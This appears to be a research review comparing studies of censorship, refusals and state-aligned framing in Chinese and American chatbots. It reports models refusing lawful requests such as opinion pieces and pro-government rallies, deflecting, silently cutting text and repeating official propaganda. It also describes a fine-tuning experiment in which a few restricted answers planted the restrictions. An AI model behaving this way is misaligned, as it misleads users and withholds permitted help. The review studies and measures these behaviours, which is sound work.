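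The pass rule is open to criticism because it measures agreement with Taiwan's official position, and Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament. He scored the answers himself, with a second reviewer for ambiguous cases. An answer that described the dispute neutrally without accepting Taiwan's sovereignty would fail. Under the written criteria, an answer that mentioned the "One China principle" only to explain Beijing's claim would also fail. Mistral Large 3, a French model, scored 4 in Chinese and 3 in English.

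The data don't fully support the paper's claims about language. The paper states that 15 of the 17 models treated the two languages differently, but in its results five models, including Qwen3 Max and R1, had identical outcomes in both, which leaves 12. Three Chinese models scored lower in English than in Chinese, and Ko suggests that their developers may have tuned them to spread propaganda in English, but for two of the three the difference is a single question.

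DeepSeek Chat's difference is larger. It passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English, and none the other way round. Ko reports a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. But his formula is an approximation that works poorly with only four differing answers, and the exact version of the test gives 0.125. In Ozerov's larger comparison, Chinese models were instead more favourable to Beijing in Chinese. Ko's study is good evidence that several Chinese models repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan, but it does little to show a special effort aimed at English speakers.

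### Two measurements of one Qwen model

Qwen has attracted attention because many companies build on it. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, from October 2026, reports more than three billion downloads and lists Airbnb and Uber among Qwen's users. It also describes research in which Qwen didn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. An example like this shows that a restriction exists, but measuring how often it applies requires repeated questions.

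Later that month, the company Interpretic AI published a censorship rate for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), Interpretic used Pan and Xu's prompts in Chinese and had a judge model decide whether each answer was censored. It classed 113 of the prompts as politically sensitive and counted 98 of the answers to them (86.7%) as censored. For its own modified version of Qwen, it counted 4 of 113.

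Interpretic publishes the modified model, so it has an interest in a large difference. It didn't name the judge model or say whether people checked the labels. Its count of sensitive questions also differs slightly from that of Pan and Xu, who marked 30 of the 145 questions as less sensitive, leaving 115.

Nous Research, another company promoting a modified version, got a very different number for the same model. It found that Qwen3.8-27B adopted the Chinese government's official line in 22% of its answers, compared with less than 1% for Nous's version, according to Webrazzi's *Nous Research'ün Batılı değerlerle yeniden eğittiği Çin merkezli Qwen modeli* (2026).

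The two figures can both be right, because "censored" can include refusals, evasions and omissions, while Nous Research counted answers that took the official line. A model that refused most questions and gave official answers to the rest would score high on Interpretic's measure and low on Nous Research's. But neither company's figure is a good guide to what an ordinary user would see, and both companies gain if customers think the original Qwen needs fixing.

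### Where the 85% comes from

Articles about DeepSeek often repeat that its R1 model refuses 85% of politically controversial questions. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* credits the number only to "one study". The study is probably a test published in January 2025 by Promptfoo, an American company that makes software for testing models. Promptfoo reported that R1 refused 1,156 of 1,360 prompts on subjects sensitive in China, which is exactly 85%.

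The 85% figure therefore describes R1's replies to a list of questions built around sensitive subjects. It isn't R1's refusal rate for political questions in general or for all questions, and it doesn't apply to DeepSeek's later models, which need separate tests.

### Why the numbers disagree

The table sets the main results side by side. Almost every row counts something different.

| Test | Questions | Language | What it counts | Result |
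|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | 145 on Chinese politics | Chinese | Short refusals and missing replies | BaiChuan 60%, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32%, ChatGLM 10% |
| Promptfoo | 1,360 on sensitive subjects | English | Refusals | DeepSeek R1 85% |
| Aleph Alpha, reported by Jarvis AI | 967 on sensitive subjects | – | Balanced answers | Six Chinese models, 17–41% |
| Ozerov | Hundreds on China | Five, counting both Chinese scripts | Lean from −1 to +1 | Most recent Chinese models rarely refuse |
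| *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* | 10 on Taiwan | Chinese and English | Answers that accept Taiwan's sovereignty | Six Chinese models, 0–6 out of 10 |
| Interpretic AI | 113 of Pan and Xu's | Chinese | "Censored" answers | Qwen3.8-27B 87% |
| CEIAS | Sensitive topics in other countries | – | Switches to Chinese official messaging | Kimi about 33%, DeepSeek about 25% |

The choice of questions probably affects refusal rates most. Chinese models refused questions about the dissidents on Pan and Xu's list far more often than questions about the presidents and laws on it.

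Results can vary widely with language, as GLM's 64% in Chinese and 47% in English suggest. They can also vary widely with the model version, and "DeepSeek" refers to at least four different models in these studies.

How a model is accessed can also affect its measured refusal rate. Ko reached all 17 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different providers, and could not always tell a provider's filter from the model's own behaviour. The public research project SpeechMap found an unusual number of errors when it tested Qwen-Max through its commercial interface in May 2025, and attributed them to an extra layer of censorship.

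The scoring of refusals can reverse a conclusion. Ozerov's charts let the reader count a refusal as neutral, count it as fully pro-China, or exclude it. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and answers the other 40 critically. Its score is −0.4 (mildly critical of Beijing) if refusals count as neutral, +0.2 (mildly favourable) if they count as pro-China, and −1 (as critical as possible) if they are excluded.

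### Why these rates can't be compared with China's pass marks

DeepSeek's 36% refusal rate doesn't show that the model fails the Chinese standard's 95% threshold. The threshold applies only to the refusal bank, and Pan and Xu didn't divide their list into questions to refuse and questions to answer, because they designed it to compare models with one another.

Suppose Chinese officials want a model to refuse the 115 more sensitive questions and answer the other 30. A fully compliant model would then have a refusal rate of 79%. If officials instead regarded all 145 as ordinary requests for information, the rate should be no more than 5%. BaiChuan's 60% would be too low in the first case and far too high in the second, and the standard doesn't make clear which case applies.

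The other benchmarks are no easier to convert. Aleph Alpha's benchmark gives higher scores to balanced answers, but a balanced account of Xinjiang could count as harming the national image under the standard's qualified rate, so a model with a very low score for balance might do well in a Chinese assessment. The qualified rate also covers matters such as trade secrets and privacy, which none of these political benchmarks test for.

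The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that the CAC has also tested models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba with its own questions on sensitive topics and President Xi. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said the process took months. A developer may adjust its model repeatedly during that time, and the version that passes may not be the one researchers can access from abroad.

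An outsider could get closer by writing two question banks that follow the standard's appendix, testing the version of the model offered in mainland China on them, and having people score the replies. The result would still depend on the outsider's guess about which questions belong in which bank.

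## What happens in the public apps and services

Most people use DeepSeek or Qwen through an app or website, where they encounter the company's filters and hidden instructions as well as the model. Software developers usually connect through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send questions to the model. An API can also have filters, though not necessarily the same ones as the app. A test of either one measures the whole service, so finding out which part caused a refusal takes extra work.

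### How often five chatbots block a question

Ablove and colleagues tested five chatbots in March 2025. They asked each chatbot 240 questions (80 in three language versions) five times, for 1,200 attempts per service. The table counts only blocks by filters, not refusals the model itself wrote. The shares of attempts are calculated from the study's counts.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once | Share of attempts blocked | Where most blocks occurred |
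|---|---:|---:|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 (78%) | 42% | On the reply |
| Kimi | 117 (49%) | 32% | On the reply |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) | 19% | On the reply |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) | About 19% | On the question |
| Doubao | 14 (6%) | At most 6% | On the question |

When a filter at DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question once, it blocked that question all five times it was asked. Blocks on replies were much less consistent. In the study, there were 349 cases where a service blocked its reply to a question at least once, but it blocked all five replies in only 29 of them. The model words its answer differently each time, so the filter checks different text. A user who gets a warning can therefore sometimes get an answer by asking again.

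Doubao's filter would find little to block if its model had learned to give bland or official answers, so a low block rate doesn't show that Doubao is the most open of the five. Ablove and colleagues checked the services from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found that the filters worked in the same way, but they didn't test from mainland China, so the table can't show what people there see.

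### Answers that vanish

As in the earlier Qwen example, the filters at DeepSeek and Kimi check a reply while the model is still writing it, and if they block it, an error message replaces whatever the user could already see. A company could avoid these visible deletions by checking the whole reply before displaying any of it, but users would have to wait longer.

Much of the answer has often reached the user before it is blocked. DeepSeek's and Qwen's blocked replies were on average nearly as long as their complete ones. Baidu-Chat sends the full answer to the user's computer but displays only the beginning, sometimes just a word or two.

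Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation, saw a deletion of this kind when it tested DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen in 2025. According to its report *Controlling information in the age of AI* (republished on ecoi.net), DeepSeek began listing China's Nobel laureates, but the whole list disappeared as Liu Xiaobo's name started to appear. An answer comparing Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin also disappeared, and RSF attributes this to the mention of Xi.

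RSF didn't examine the network traffic, so it inferred the cause from the timing. The inference is plausible because Ablove and colleagues found that DeepSeek's filter removed the reply to "Who is the leader of China?" at least four times out of five in every language they tried.

DeepSeek was still deleting answers in late 2026. On the night of 17 November, a research group asked it in Spanish whether Weibo and other Chinese platforms delete feminist posts or accounts, and saved what was on the screen a few seconds later. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had by then found 29 search results, opened five pages and begun a summary, which described the CAC's clean-up campaigns as targeting the "promotion of extreme feminism". When the group looked again, all of this was gone, and the page displayed "Sorry, that is beyond my current scope. Let's talk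 about something else."

The deleted summary was accurate, and the CAC had announced the campaign in January 2025. A filter that removes a description of the regulator's own policy is probably blocking more than the regulator wants, as Qwen's filter probably was when it removed the name of China's leader.

The lab asked nine models, four of them Chinese, six questions in both Spanish and Chinese. Text disappeared in two exchanges, out of 108 if the lab asked each question once in each language. One night of testing is too little to give a reliable rate. The saved screen shows that the text was there, but not whether the filter reacted to the reasoning, the search results or the beginning of the answer.

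Web search may make deletions more likely. In the March 2025 tests, 88% of DeepSeek's replies went unblocked when the service skipped the search, compared with 22% when it completed one. Search results bring in text from foreign news sites, which could trigger the filter. But DeepSeek completed a search in only about 15% of cases, and those may have involved more sensitive questions.

### Answers that seem to follow a script

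RSF used more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. It set its accounts' location to New York and the language to simplified Chinese. None of the three chatbots gave any information about Liu Xiaobo's life. All three praised China's "whole-process people's democracy", the Communist Party's term, when asked to compare Chinese and Western democracy.

DeepSeek refused most often and most openly. Ernie and Qwen gave longer answers, some of which were worse for the user than a refusal. Qwen called reports of camps for Uyghurs "baseless speculation", and Ernie called the investigations behind those reports rumours spread by hostile forces.

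On some subjects, the wording of the answers hardly varied. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked DeepSeek twice why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison and got two nearly identical replies, neither of which named her. Both praised China's judiciary as independent and warned against disinformation. RSF thought such answers seemed to come from an official database.

Replies varied more in other tests. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen five times in simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, was dismissed. One reply denied that he had been dismissed and called the change a normal rotation of officials. The other four gave "lifestyle issues" as the official reason and mentioned reports of an affair. If RSF had asked Qwen this question only once or twice, it could easily have seen only one of these two answers.

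RSF also reports almost identical results in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin, but in the larger comparisons the language often changed the answer. In Ablove and colleagues' tests, Qwen blocked two questions about disputed sovereignty in English but usually answered the Chinese versions.

RSF campaigns for press freedom in China, and one of its questions was about China's place in RSF's own press freedom index. RSF doesn't report how many of the 100-odd prompts led to each kind of answer. The test provides useful examples that other users could try to reproduce, but it can't show how often the three chatbots give official answers.

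In August 2026, Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reported on a more recent audit by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard tested seven Chinese chatbots on ten false pro-China claims, and the chatbots failed to debunk them 53% of the time. This audit has a similar limitation, because ten claims are too few to estimate how a chatbot handles false claims in general.

### DeepSeek's reasoning compared with its answers

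R1 writes out its reasoning before it gives a final answer, and DeepSeek's API returns both. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* compared the two to look for subjects that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer.

The researchers took 646 topics from the archive of China Digital Times, a news organisation that preserves articles removed by Chinese censors. In February and March 2025, they asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each as a social issue in China. They also asked about 20 topics unrelated to China, including the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal, internet censorship in Iran and "Florida Man".

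| What the API returned | Sensitive topics | Share of 646 |
|---|---:|---:|
| The error message "Content Exists Risk" | 4 | 0.6% |
| An empty reply | 8 | 1.2% |
| Reasoning on the topic, but an answer with none of its keywords | 72 | 11.1% |
| None of these | 562 | 87.0% |

The study calls the first two outcomes Type 1 censorship (1.9% together) and the third Type 2. Most Type 2 replies are deflections, and they outnumbered the errors and empty replies by six to one. Only four of the 646 requests returned an error message, so counting errors alone would miss most of the censorship.

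R1 deflected more often on specific events than on general issues. Questions about the legal system, politics and history had the highest rates of suppression, while those about science, technology, the environment and rural life had none. None of the 20 comparison topics led to either type of suppression, but that is a small sample. If R1 suppressed 13% of replies on every subject, there would still be about a 6% chance of finding no suppression in 20 questions.

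Counting keywords is a crude way to find deflections. An answer that discusses a protest without repeating the prompt's words scores zero, the same as an answer about something else, so the 11.1% could be too high as a measure of deflection. It also leaves out most official answers. For example, an answer that calls Taiwan an inalienable part of China passes because it contains the keyword "Taiwan".

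The study also tried to reconstruct what R1 would have said without suppression. The researchers gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, and treated V3's reply as the expected answer. R1's actual answers on specific events often lacked words such as "transparency", "suggestion" and "fact". Its answers on general issues more often contained "innovation" and "enhance", words common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

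This is much weaker evidence than the comparison of reasoning and answer. V3 is a different model with its own restrictions, and it received R1's notes as if they were a new question. Some of the words most often missing from R1's answers were "comment", "dimension" and "objective", which V3 might well use when reviewing notes. "Innovation" is also an ordinary word in discussions of the economy.

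### The same texts every two weeks

Because a single audit can't detect change, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* sent the same material to DeepSeek and OpenAI models about every two weeks from July to September 2025. The researchers chose 421 topics: 401 from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese internet. They collected 3,121 English Wikipedia pages on these topics and used software to translate them into Chinese. In each request, they told the model to repeat the text of one page.

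| Model | Refusal rate, all pages | Refusal rate, Chinese sensitive topics |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |

GPT-4.1 refused more often than DeepSeek overall, but about 70% of its refusals gave the length of the text as the reason. GPT-4.1's most-refused category was American political figures, led by Joe Biden, while DeepSeek's was Chinese sensitive topics. In English, DeepSeek most often refused pages on free speech and liberalism in China, and in Chinese it most often refused pages on the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule.

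DeepSeek's overall refusal rate is low mainly because few of the pages concern China. The 20 sensitive topics have at most ten pages each, or about 6% of the collection. At a refusal rate of 31%, these pages would account for about 60 of the roughly 80 refusals in each round, leaving a rate well under 1% for all other pages. The 31% rate is close to DeepSeek's 36% on the 145 political questions described earlier.

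The task also made refusal less likely, because repeating an encyclopedia article doesn't require the model to give a view, and the researchers picked Wikipedia for its neutral tone. They counted error messages and stock phrases such as "beyond my current scope" as refusals, but not replies in which the model changed the text without saying so.

Purpose-built question sets have the opposite bias, because their designers look for questions that models refuse. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) examined a public set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Communist Party. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them, because many asked for something harmful regardless of the country involved. The set is probably connected with Promptfoo's test, in which R1 refused the same number of prompts. If so, many of the refusals behind Promptfoo's well-known 85% refusal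 rate may have had little to do with Chinese politics.

The largest changes over the summer were in OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% in two weeks, and GPT-5's rate for abortion rose from zero to 20%. With about ten pages per topic, these increases amount to around four pages and two pages. The researchers then sent GPT-4.1 a page on anti-abortion movements, which it had not refused before, another 100 times, and it refused 75 times. A single request per round can therefore make an inconsistent model seem to have changed, although the researchers concluded that refusals on abortion probably did increase.

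DeepSeek switched between refusing and replying between rounds on only seven English pages and three Chinese ones, compared with 173 pages for GPT-4.1. Its refusals in Chinese came as the "Content Exists Risk" error, so this stability may come from a filter on the question. Such filters were the most consistent kind of block in Ablove and colleagues' tests.

A model's behaviour can change even when its refusal rate stays stable. In February 2025, before the regular monitoring began, DeepSeek refused to repeat the Wikipedia page on Taiwan in Chinese, English, Spanish and French, but not in Russian. By April, it was replacing the page with a statement that Taiwan is part of China. The study's method would count the February reply as a refusal and the April one as compliance. DeepSeek released a new version of V3 in March, which may explain the difference.

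### The hosted service and the downloaded copy

Researchers can test whether a restriction comes from the service or the model by asking a hosted service and a downloaded copy of its model the same questions. If the service blocks a question that the copy answers, the cause is on the company's server, usually a filter but possibly a hidden instruction. If the copy also refuses, or gives the same official answer, the restriction is in the weights. The comparison works only if both run the same version with similar settings and the researchers repeat each question.

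Naseh and colleagues studied the downloadable version of R1. They gathered questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, dropped those that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept about 10,030 that R1 would not answer properly. R1 skipped its usual reasoning on these questions, giving a stock answer favourable to China to 97.3% of them and openly refusing the other 2.7%.

These percentages describe questions chosen because R1 restricted them, so they don't measure how often it restricts questions in general. They do show that the official answers are in the weights. This is a simpler explanation than a database for the near-identical replies that made RSF suspect one, because a downloaded copy produces such replies with no connection to the company.

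Some refusals in the hosted service also appear to come from training. One refusal in *R1dacted* begins "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question" and continues with a line about being a helpful and harmless assistant. Ablove and colleagues recorded the same two sentences 36 times on DeepSeek's website and found no sign of a block in the traffic.

Filters seem to account for most of V3's restrictions, and training for a larger share of R1's. When Naseh and colleagues ran V3 on Microsoft's Azure service instead of DeepSeek's own servers, it gave an official answer to 12.9% of the questions that R1 had restricted and refused 0.5%. DeepSeek's website was running V3 when Ablove and colleagues found that filters blocked more than a third of their questions at least once. However, the two studies used different questions, and Azure may apply filters of its own.

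DeepSeek's smaller "distilled" versions of R1, which are Qwen and Llama models trained on R1's output, restricted no more than 0.3% of the same questions. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* is therefore misleading when it describes R1's restrictions as passing on to distilled models. Restrictions can pass to a model through its training data, though. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 restricted answers about Taiwan to 1,000 other training examples, the resulting model restricted 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan.

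This result also undermines the API audit's claim that it found less blocking than *R1dacted* because that paper had tested distilled versions with stricter moderation. Both studies tested the full R1, and their results conflict. For *R1dacted*, Naseh and colleagues wrote 30 new questions for each of 96 sensitive categories, and R1 restricted more than 90% of the questions in 86 of those categories. The API audit found suppression on 13% of its topics.

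Different definitions can't fully explain this gap. R1's restricted replies in *R1dacted* contained no reasoning, whereas in the API audit R1 wrote reasoning on the topic for all but 12 of the 646 prompts. The wording of the prompts, the choice of topics or a setting on DeepSeek's server could explain the difference. Sending the audit's 646 prompts to a downloaded copy of the same R1 would show whether the server is responsible.

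## Experiments that change one detail of the request

To find out which feature of a request triggers a restriction, researchers send one model two requests that differ in a single detail, such as the name of a city. If the model consistently helps with one version and refuses the other across many such pairs, the detail must be the reason. Comparing a hosted service with a downloaded copy can show where a restriction is applied, but not which feature of a request triggers it.

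Giving one model both versions of a request isolates the effect of the changed detail because everything else about the model stays the same. For example, a model that is generally quick to refuse will refuse both versions, so that tendency won't be mistaken for an effect of the detail. Comparing different models can't isolate the detail because they differ in too many other respects.

Such an experiment still can't explain how the model came to react to the detail, or whether a law was responsible.

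### 216 requests from an ordinary citizen

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues published an experiment on ten models. Four are Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four are American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and two are small open-weight models. The researchers wrote 216 political requests in English that vary in three ways:

- the place, which is a pair of Chinese cities, a pair of cities in a foreign democracy or a pair of invented towns
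- the action, which is either organising other people or writing an opinion piece alone
- the direction, which is support for a government policy or opposition to it.

Each of 18 policy topics, from the minimum wage to protest zones, appears in all twelve combinations. One request is for help organising a peaceful and lawful protest against the government's rules on registering the press. Three versions of it differ only in the name of the government and the cities where the protest takes place, which are Xi'an and Suzhou, Tokyo and Osaka, or the invented Oakridge and Pineville. The invented towns show whether naming any place at all is enough to cause a refusal.

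Two AI reviewers labelled every reply and agreed about 97% of the time on whether it was a refusal. People then checked a sample of 480 replies and found refusal rates of 77.3% for requests about China and 21.6% for requests about foreign countries, a slightly smaller gap than in the full results.

### When the setting is China

The table gives the refusal rates. Each row covers four models.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place | Organising, all places | Opinion, all places |
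|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |

Changing the setting from a foreign country to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points. The models treated invented towns and foreign cities nearly the same, so they were reacting to China rather than to place names in general.

Kimi offered a practical framework for organising a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When the request named Chinese cities instead, it replied that citizens may express their opinions in accordance with the law and pointed the user to official channels.

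The four Chinese models were far from uniform.

| Model | Refusal rate, China | Refusal rate, foreign | Organising minus opinion, percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 |

Doubao refused most often, even when asked about foreign countries, but it had the fewest filter blocks of the five services that Ablove and colleagues tested in 2025. The two studies used different questions and versions, but the contrast is consistent with the suspicion that Doubao's filter had little to block because the model was already cautious.

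Two requests with the same wording can still differ in meaning. Organising a protest in Wuhan is riskier than organising one in Amsterdam, even if the request describes both as lawful. A few requests mention policies with no obvious Chinese counterpart, such as voter-ID requirements or a redistricting plan, so a response that objects to the premise could be reasonable. But only six of the 18 topics concern elections, so false premises can't explain most of the gap.

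The danger to the user could explain more of it. All the foreign countries in the experiment are democracies. Adding cities in Russia or Iran would help show whether the models treat China as a special case or are cautious about any country where protest is dangerous.

### Organising people and expressing an opinion

The distinction between organising and opinion comes from research on Chinese social media. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that could lead to collective action. Criticism can be useful to an authoritarian government because it exposes corrupt officials and failed policies. A crowd is more dangerous because people are more willing to take part when they see that others will join. A censor who follows this reasoning would be wary even of a crowd that supports the government.

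Liu and colleagues found signs of the same reasoning in the Chinese models.

| Request | Opinion | Organising |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

The Chinese models refused more than half of the requests for help with a rally in favour of the government, which a model trained only to protect the government from criticism should accept. Making a request oppose the government raised the refusal rate by 15 points on average, while making it about organising raised it by 27.

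The DeepSeek audit described earlier, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, provides some support using a different method. It found that R1's answers departed most from its reasoning when the prompt mentioned the Chinese government or contained mobilising language.

The models might be more likely to refuse any request to organise an event, whether or not it is political. To check, Liu and colleagues included 12 non-political requests, such as one for a charity book drive. The published rates imply that the Chinese models refused three of 24 requests to organise such an event and one of 24 to write about it. The increase from writing to organising was about 19 points larger for political requests, but the evidence for that difference is uncertain. It is statistically significant if the topics are treated as the sample (p = 0.037) but not if the four models are (p = 0.26).

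The theory also implies that organising should matter most when the setting is China, where a crowd could threaten the Chinese government. But the gap in refusal rates between organising and opinion requests about China could have been at most 28 points, barely more than the average of 27 for all places. The Chinese models refused 248 of the 288 requests about China, and the gap would have reached 28 points only if the other 40 had all been requests for opinion pieces. Mentioning China was usually enough for a refusal. DeepSeek, for instance, refused organising requests no more often than opinion requests.

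### Criticism that organises nobody

The Chinese models refused 42% of the requests for an opinion piece opposing a government policy. Going by the social media research, a censor would mostly allow these requests, because they involve no recruiting or coordination. The 42% covers all three settings, including requests to criticise governments other than China's.

One possible explanation is that the models can't tell criticism from organising. Liu and colleagues tested this by asking the four Chinese models to classify the same requests, in Chinese, by their potential for collective action instead of helping with them. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly classified criticism as having no potential for collective action 95.2% of the time.

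In 61 of 72 attempts, Doubao refused even to label a political request to organise people in China, though it labelled every non-political request. The test therefore can't establish whether Doubao recognises the distinction.

Each of the other three models refused some of the requests that it had itself labelled as not organising anyone (35% for DeepSeek, 18% for Qwen and 8% for Kimi). These figures are only approximate because they combine labels given in Chinese with refusals given in English, and because they include support for the government as well as criticism.

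Liu and colleagues suggest collateral censorship as one reason developers may draw the boundary too widely. A government can learn from its citizens' complaints, but a chatbot company gains little from helping people write them. General safety training could also have made the models more likely to refuse anything that sounds political, and the training text could have contributed. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

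### American models also react to China

American models refused 22.9% of the requests set in China, but almost none of those set in a foreign democracy or an invented town. The published totals imply that nearly all these refusals were of requests to organise people, and that the models refused about 45% of the organising requests set in China. They refused more often when the crowd would oppose the government.

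Chinese rules probably don't explain why Claude or GPT-5.5 refuses. Their developers may have taught them to avoid exposing users to danger, or the models may have learned from their training text that protest in China is risky. Either way, a model can become sensitive to China without having to pass a Chinese assessment. The Chinese models differ mainly in how strongly they react and in how often they refuse to help even with an opinion piece, which the American models almost never did.

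Liu and colleagues also ran an ordinary comparison between Chinese and American models, which shows how fragile such comparisons are. They used 58 requests for help with authoritarian abuses, such as manipulating an election, and 58 non-political harmful requests of similar severity. The Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and the American models refused 64.7%. For the non-political requests, the rates were 100% and 94.3%. The gap between the two groups was therefore 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests.

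That difference isn't statistically significant. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about 24% of them would produce a difference at least as large. Much of the difference comes from Gemini, which refused only 20.7% of the political requests. GPT-5.5 refused 89.7%, more than DeepSeek. Without Gemini and GPT-4o, the difference disappears.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) compared questions about China with similar questions about Western events. For example, it paired the Tiananmen crackdown with the 1970 shooting of student protesters at Kent State University in Ohio. Of the 38 models with usable results, 29 restricted the two kinds of question at rates within 10 points of each other. Four restricted the China questions at least 20 points more often. Three of these were Chinese, including Baidu's Ernie (74 points), and the fourth was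 Amazon's Nova (38 points).

Frank's test gave very different results when the number of question pairs rose from eight in an earlier round to 32. Kimi K2's gap fell from 88 points to 9, and Ernie's went from −50 to +74. A few pairs of questions are weak evidence, even when they are well matched.

### The same requests in Chinese

When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese models, organising raised the refusal rate by about 29 points, much as in English. The effect of place shrank from 62 points to about 18, and deflections rose from 2% to 23% of political replies.

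The researchers define deflection more narrowly here than the rest of this report does. They count a reply that only sends the user to official channels as a refusal. The 23% are replies that redirect or hedge but still provide some of the requested help. If these also count as failures to help, the effect of place in Chinese rises from 18 points to 32, still only about half the effect in English. A change from refusal to deflection therefore explains only part of the difference between the languages.

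The Chinese models answered most of the requests they had first refused in English once the requests were reworded, so a high refusal rate doesn't mean that a restriction is secure. Even when the refusal rate in Chinese is low, users may not get what they asked for.

An experiment can change only the language of a request. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) gave four models 36,000 writing tasks each, half in English and half in Chinese, with the same content in both. The tasks covered 60 political issues and resembled ordinary requests, such as outlining a report or plotting a novel. The models rarely refused (5.3% or less in every condition), so the researchers studied the position each text took.

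| Model | Entirely positive texts on China issues, English | Entirely positive texts on China issues, Chinese |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Qwen-3 | 6.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.3 | 7.0% | 16.7% |

The two American models moved in the same direction as the Chinese ones, but by less. Across all issues, changing the language affected the texts slightly more than switching from an American to a Chinese model. Lim and Röttger warn that their comparison of American and Chinese models is only descriptive.

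*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) found a similar effect with 1,200 questions. In Simplified Chinese, 6.8% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and 4.8% of those from OpenAI's o3-mini-high got a propaganda label. In English, only one answer from R1 and two from o3-mini-high did. The percentages understate the difference between the two models' answers, because R1 added many more official Chinese phrases that weren't in the question.

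### Why deflections are hard to count

People usually agree on what counts as an open refusal, but they disagree much more about evasion. In Frank's study, two people labelled 128 replies in Chinese. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 1.0 for refusals, 0.79 for propaganda and 0.40 for evasion. Judge models did no better, finding two to three times as many political evasions as people did.

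The rise in deflection from 2% to 23% in the Chinese-language experiment needs the same caution. Liu and colleagues had both AI reviewers sort 3,436 English replies into full help, partial help and refusal. The reviewers agreed on partial help for only five replies, while for another 403 only one of them chose it. The researchers later resolved these disagreements for the English replies, but not yet for the Chinese ones. The change is so large that deflection probably did increase, but 23% is a rough figure.

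An audit that leaves out deflections and official answers can be misleading. Frank asked successive Qwen models 16 accusatory or provocative questions about China in Chinese. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused four of them, while two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none. A judge model scored each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure official talking points), and the average rose from 4.83 to 5.00. Counting only refusals would therefore have made it look as if Alibaba had relaxed its restrictions. The sample is small, and the judge model rated two of one newer model's answers as partly resembling refusals.

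Deflection may not be the most common alternative to refusal. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) examined models that accept images as well as text. Among answers that followed the state's line, 75% replaced a sensitive term or fact with a milder one, 52% endorsed the official position and 15% deflected. An answer could do more than one of these. The mix was nearly the same in English and Chinese, although official framing was more frequent in Chinese.

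The same difficulty arises with American models. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* found that GPT-5 cut text without notice, and it notes that OpenAI's developers have said they want future models to withhold content in this less explicit way.

### Official messages in answers about other countries

CEIAS also changed only the country in the question, but it asked for information instead of help with political action. The experiment followed a report by Estonia's foreign intelligence agency, which said, according to Axios, that DeepSeek "inserts Chinese propaganda into its answers" on security matters. CEIAS wanted to know whether the same thing happened with other countries and other Chinese models.

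In April 2026, it put 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan to DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5. The subjects ranged from food and geography to elections, human rights and the war in Ukraine. Claude, Anthropic's model, scored each answer from 0 to 3. A score of 0 meant that any mention of China was relevant to the question, and a score of 3 meant that the answer barely addressed the country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric.

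When asked how Australia views the current international order, Kimi began with a sentence about Australia, then praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and China's commitment to "a community with a shared future for mankind", one of Xi Jinping's slogans.

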